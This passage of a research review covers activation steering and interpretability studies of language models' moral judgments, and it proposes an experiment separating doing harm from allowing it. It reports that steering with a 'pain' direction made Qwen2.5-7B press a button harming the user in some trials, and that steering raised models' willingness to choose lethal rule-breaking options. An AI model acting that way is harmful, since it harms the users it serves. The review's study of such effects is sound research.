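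### Steering toward breaking a rule

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, came closest to steering a choice between acting and letting happen. In one of their dilemmas, the model chooses whether to kill a gang's leader, which is the only way to save the gang's hostages. The researchers added context that stressed the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. In most cases, this made the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the option that breaks the rule.

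They then looked for a steering vector for each kind of context in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For every training dilemma, they subtracted the last prompt token's hidden state without the context from its hidden state with the context. The vector is a weighted average of these differences,

s = sum of w(h with context − h without context) / sum of w,

where w is how much the context raised the probability of breaking the rule, or 0 if it didn't raise it. Suppose the differences for two dilemmas are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the context raised the probability by 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The vector is then (1.5, 0.5).

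The researchers added between −5 and 5 times this vector at one layer between 14 and 22, then rescaled the hidden state to its original length. The rescaling also changes the hidden state in directions other than the vector's. For example, with a vector of (1, 0) and a dose of 5, a hidden state of (3, 4) first becomes (8, 4) and then shrinks to about (4.5, 2.2). The second number falls by almost half, although the vector's second number is 0.

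On 32 dilemmas not used to make the vectors, positive doses strengthened the effect of the context, and negative doses weakened it until it reversed. At the strongest positive dose, steering had a larger effect than a system prompt telling the model to emphasise the context. At the strongest negative dose, it had a larger effect than a prompt to ignore the context, except where the context stressed the benefits of breaking the rule. Scores on tests of general ability and ethics fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

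Sauter and Schirmer interpret this as control over the model's sensitivity to context. But a vector that just promoted the rule-breaking option would have the same effect, and the weights make such a vector more likely because they give most influence to dilemmas where the context made the model more willing to break the rule. This explanation also fits the reversal better, because a model that had only stopped responding to the hostages' screams should return to its original answer, not become less willing to kill the leader than it was before it read about them.

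It is also unclear whether the vector promotes breaking rules or taking action. These would lead to different choices in some dilemmas from MoralChoice, the collection that both this study and OMIT draw on. In one, you have promised to repay a debt to a relative who no longer needs the money, and you can break the promise by doing nothing. A vector that promotes rule-breaking should make the model keep the money, while one that promotes action should make it repay. Researchers could test this without writing new dilemmas, because OMIT already identifies the inactive option in 661 of the collection's 680 difficult dilemmas.

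### Steering with a good or bad past

A choice can also depend on who is making it. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, had models choose on behalf of someone whose unrelated past conduct was good, neutral or bad. In one example, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Each of the 120 decisions had three options. The researchers rotated the option labels and averaged the results, so a preference for one label should largely cancel out.

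In eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they computed a difference-of-means direction between good and neutral histories. They chose the layer on separate validation examples, then added the direction at every token of prompts with a neutral history. The added vector was about 10% as long as a typical hidden state. Adding the vector raised the probability of the morally best option by up to 17.1 percentage points, in Gemma-2-2B, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points, in Gemma-2-9B. The change was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 tests, two per model. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering multiplied or divided the odds of the best option by more than 11 but changed its probability by less than 3 points, as can happen when most probabilities are already near 0 or 1.

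La Cava and Tagarelli used a better control than a random vector, a second direction made from favourable events that involve no moral conduct. The moral direction had a larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 23.4 points. This is hard to explain by a general distinction between good and bad, which the raffle phrases suggested might drive many moral verdicts. However, one criterion for choosing the layer was that favourable non-moral histories should have less effect there, which gives the moral direction an advantage.

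The results don't show whether the models represent doing and allowing differently, because the better option sometimes requires action and sometimes doesn't. In another decision, someone who finds a wallet with cash in it can return the money, leave it alone or take it. Adding the direction should favour returning the money, and subtracting it should favour taking the money, but both are actions. The direction therefore seems to control how well the character behaves, whether or not that requires action.

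### Buttons, questionnaires and trolleys

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with a "pain" direction while it chose between two buttons. Without steering, the model never pressed a relief button that would harm the user. With steering, 373 of 1,212 trials included a harmful choice. When relief harmed nobody, the model pressed the relief button about 74% of the time with or without steering, so the pain direction didn't just make it seek relief more often in general. But both options are button presses, so the task doesn't compare acting with letting happen. That would require a version in which the user is harmed unless the model presses something.

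In an informal 2025 experiment, researchers steered the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 with features related to words such as "moral" and "fairness". The models rated their agreement with statements about harming some people to benefit others, on a scale from 1 to 7. They usually answered 2 or 3, whereas people average about 4. Steering at strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 changed Llama 3.3's ratings less than Llama 3.1's, and a feature's label predicted its effect poorly.

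The researchers also reversed the statements. For example, they changed a statement that humiliating a man is permissible if it stops him from harming countless innocent people into one that we must risk that harm rather than humiliate him. Llama tended to disagree with both kinds of statement, so it appeared to oppose sacrificial harm in the original wording and favour it in the reversed wording. A general tendency to disagree could explain these ratings without any stable view about harm, just as a preference for "no" could explain some of OMIT's results. The reversed statements also made Llama 3.3 easier to steer.

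In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internals, without altering them, as it considered 31 versions of the trolley problem. The versions varied how the trolley could be diverted or who was on the tracks. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases, recommended against it in one and gave no definite answer in 11. This same model answered "no" to both versions of about half of OMIT's dilemmas, so its apparent preference for inaction depends heavily on the dilemma and the format. If a steering experiment forced the model to choose in the 11 undecided cases, even a slight bias toward one word might determine the answer.

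About 5% of the neurons recorded in the trolley cases had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these was typically third in the list, compared with ninth for other moral prompts. Other prominent neurons had descriptions that matched the mechanism in the story, such as a lever. These observations suggest neurons to test, but they don't show which ones affect the verdict.

### The contrast that nobody has tested

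*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* notes that most earlier studies compared moral text with immoral or neutral text. Such comparisons usually change the outcome along with the conduct, which helps explain the lack of work on doing and allowing harm. Interventions on intention and obligation have changed models' answers about blame, but these studies did not compare doing harm with allowing it. Xu and Sun found that vectors named after rival ethical theories had nearly the same effects at low strengths, so these vectors don't solve the problem.

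A suitable experiment would use stories that differ only in who started the harm. For example, Mara opens a gas valve while Joan watches. Both know that the gas will kill Tom in the next room, both want him dead, and either could close the valve, but they walk away and he dies. A second version uses the same words with the two names swapped, so Joan opens the valve while Mara watches. The question is always about Mara, who kills Tom in the first version and lets him die in the second.

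Other versions would add four people to the room with Tom, to see how much the number of deaths matters. Harmless pairs would use a valve that supplies a garden fountain. All the stories should say that neither woman harms anyone afterwards, so that the model can't treat Mara as more dangerous when she opened the valve herself.

To separate the verdict from the word, each story needs two questions, "Was Mara's conduct acceptable?" and "Was Mara's conduct unacceptable?" Let Y be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Then

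verdict = (Y for acceptable − Y for unacceptable) / 2,

pull toward "yes" = (Y for acceptable + Y for unacceptable) / 2.

A negative verdict means disapproval, and a negative pull means that the model favours "no" whatever the question. Here are invented verdicts for a model that considers both the act and the outcome:

| | One death | Five deaths | Harmless fountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara opens the valve | −3 | −4 | +2 |
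| Joan opens the valve and Mara lets it run | −1 | −2 | +2 |

The model's verdict is harsher when Mara opens the valve than when she lets it run, and harsher when five people die than when one does. In the harmless stories, the verdict doesn't depend on who opened the valve.

### Copying only Mara's involvement

The next step is to find the part of the hidden state that represents Mara's involvement. Researchers could look for it in stories about other threats, such as fires and floods, by averaging the difference between versions where the person in question starts the threat and versions where someone else does. Call the resulting direction v, scaled to length 1. They would then copy only the part along v from the killing story to the letting-die story:

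new h = h letting die + (v·h killing − v·h letting die)v.

If v is (1, 0) and the hidden states are (4, 2) for killing and (1, 3) for letting die, the new state is (4, 3). Its first number comes from the killing story, and its second is unchanged from the letting-die story.

If the model evaluates what Mara did, the verdict on letting Tom die should move from −1 toward −3. A new verdict of −2.6, for example, would be a recovery of (−2.6 + 1) / (−3 + 1) = 0.8. Copying in the other direction should move the killing verdict from −3 toward −1. The harmless stories should stay at +2, because starting a fountain is no worse than letting it run. The other explanations predict different results:

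| What drives the answer | Before copying | After copying involvement into the letting-die story | Harmless stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Mara did | Killing −3, letting die −1 | Moves toward −3 | No change |
| The outcome alone | Both the same, for example −2, and lower for five deaths | No change | No change |
| The wording | The gap depends on the phrasing | Any change fails to carry over to new phrasings | May change too |
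| A push toward "no" | Any gap between the verdicts is unaffected | "Acceptable" falls, but the verdict stays at −1 | Answers also shift toward "no" |

The push toward "no" can easily look like a change in verdict. Suppose the letting-die story starts with Y = −1 for "acceptable" and Y = +1 for "unacceptable", so the verdict is −1 and there is no pull toward either word. An intervention that lowers both scores by 2 makes them −3 and −1. A researcher who asked only whether Mara's conduct was acceptable would see the predicted change, from −1 to −3. One who asked both questions would find that the verdict is still (−3 + 1) / 2 = −1 and that the pull is now −2.

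The stories also need varied grammar, such as "Joan watches as the valve is opened by Mara", so that a text matcher can't rely on which name comes before "opens". The same component should work in every construction, including those the researchers didn't use to find it.

The copied component might carry general disapproval as well as involvement. Researchers can test this by copying it from a killing story into the harmless stories. If it carries only involvement, the model should treat Mara as the person who started the fountain, which deserves no blame. If the verdict fell from +2 to 0, the component would be making the model more critical in general. The test also needs random directions of the same length as a control.

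### From the verdict to the choice

The invented numbers also imply when the intervention should change a choice. Suppose the gas is already flowing toward five people, and Mara can save them only by diverting it to a room where one person will die. The model rates killing one person at −3 and letting five die at −2, so it should advise her to do nothing. Copying the involvement component into the description of letting five die should move that rating from −2 toward −4. Once the rating falls below −3, the model should advise diverting the gas.

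A vector that simply favoured action would make the same choice more likely, so the test also needs cases where diverting the gas kills one person and saves nobody. Increasing Mara's involvement in the existing threat shouldn't make the model recommend diverting the gas in those cases. The options should also appear in both orders and under different labels. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers are sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

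As a further check, the model could state its decision in its own words instead of choosing from answer options, which would avoid any bias toward a particular option. Huang had models do this and used two other models to classify the decisions. The two classifying models agreed 99.3% of the time.

Researchers could also compare copying with steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this at one layer, adding a vector in one run and, in another, copying in the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer. With either method, researchers should edit both names, the verb and the tokens that follow, in the early and middle layers, because the model may retrieve who opened the valve from any of these places.

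Copying the involvement component might leave the verdict at −1. If copying the whole hidden state at those tokens still moved it to −3, the model's verdict would depend on something else that differs between the stories. If neither copy changed the verdict, the researchers would have edited the wrong place and learned little about how the model judges Mara.
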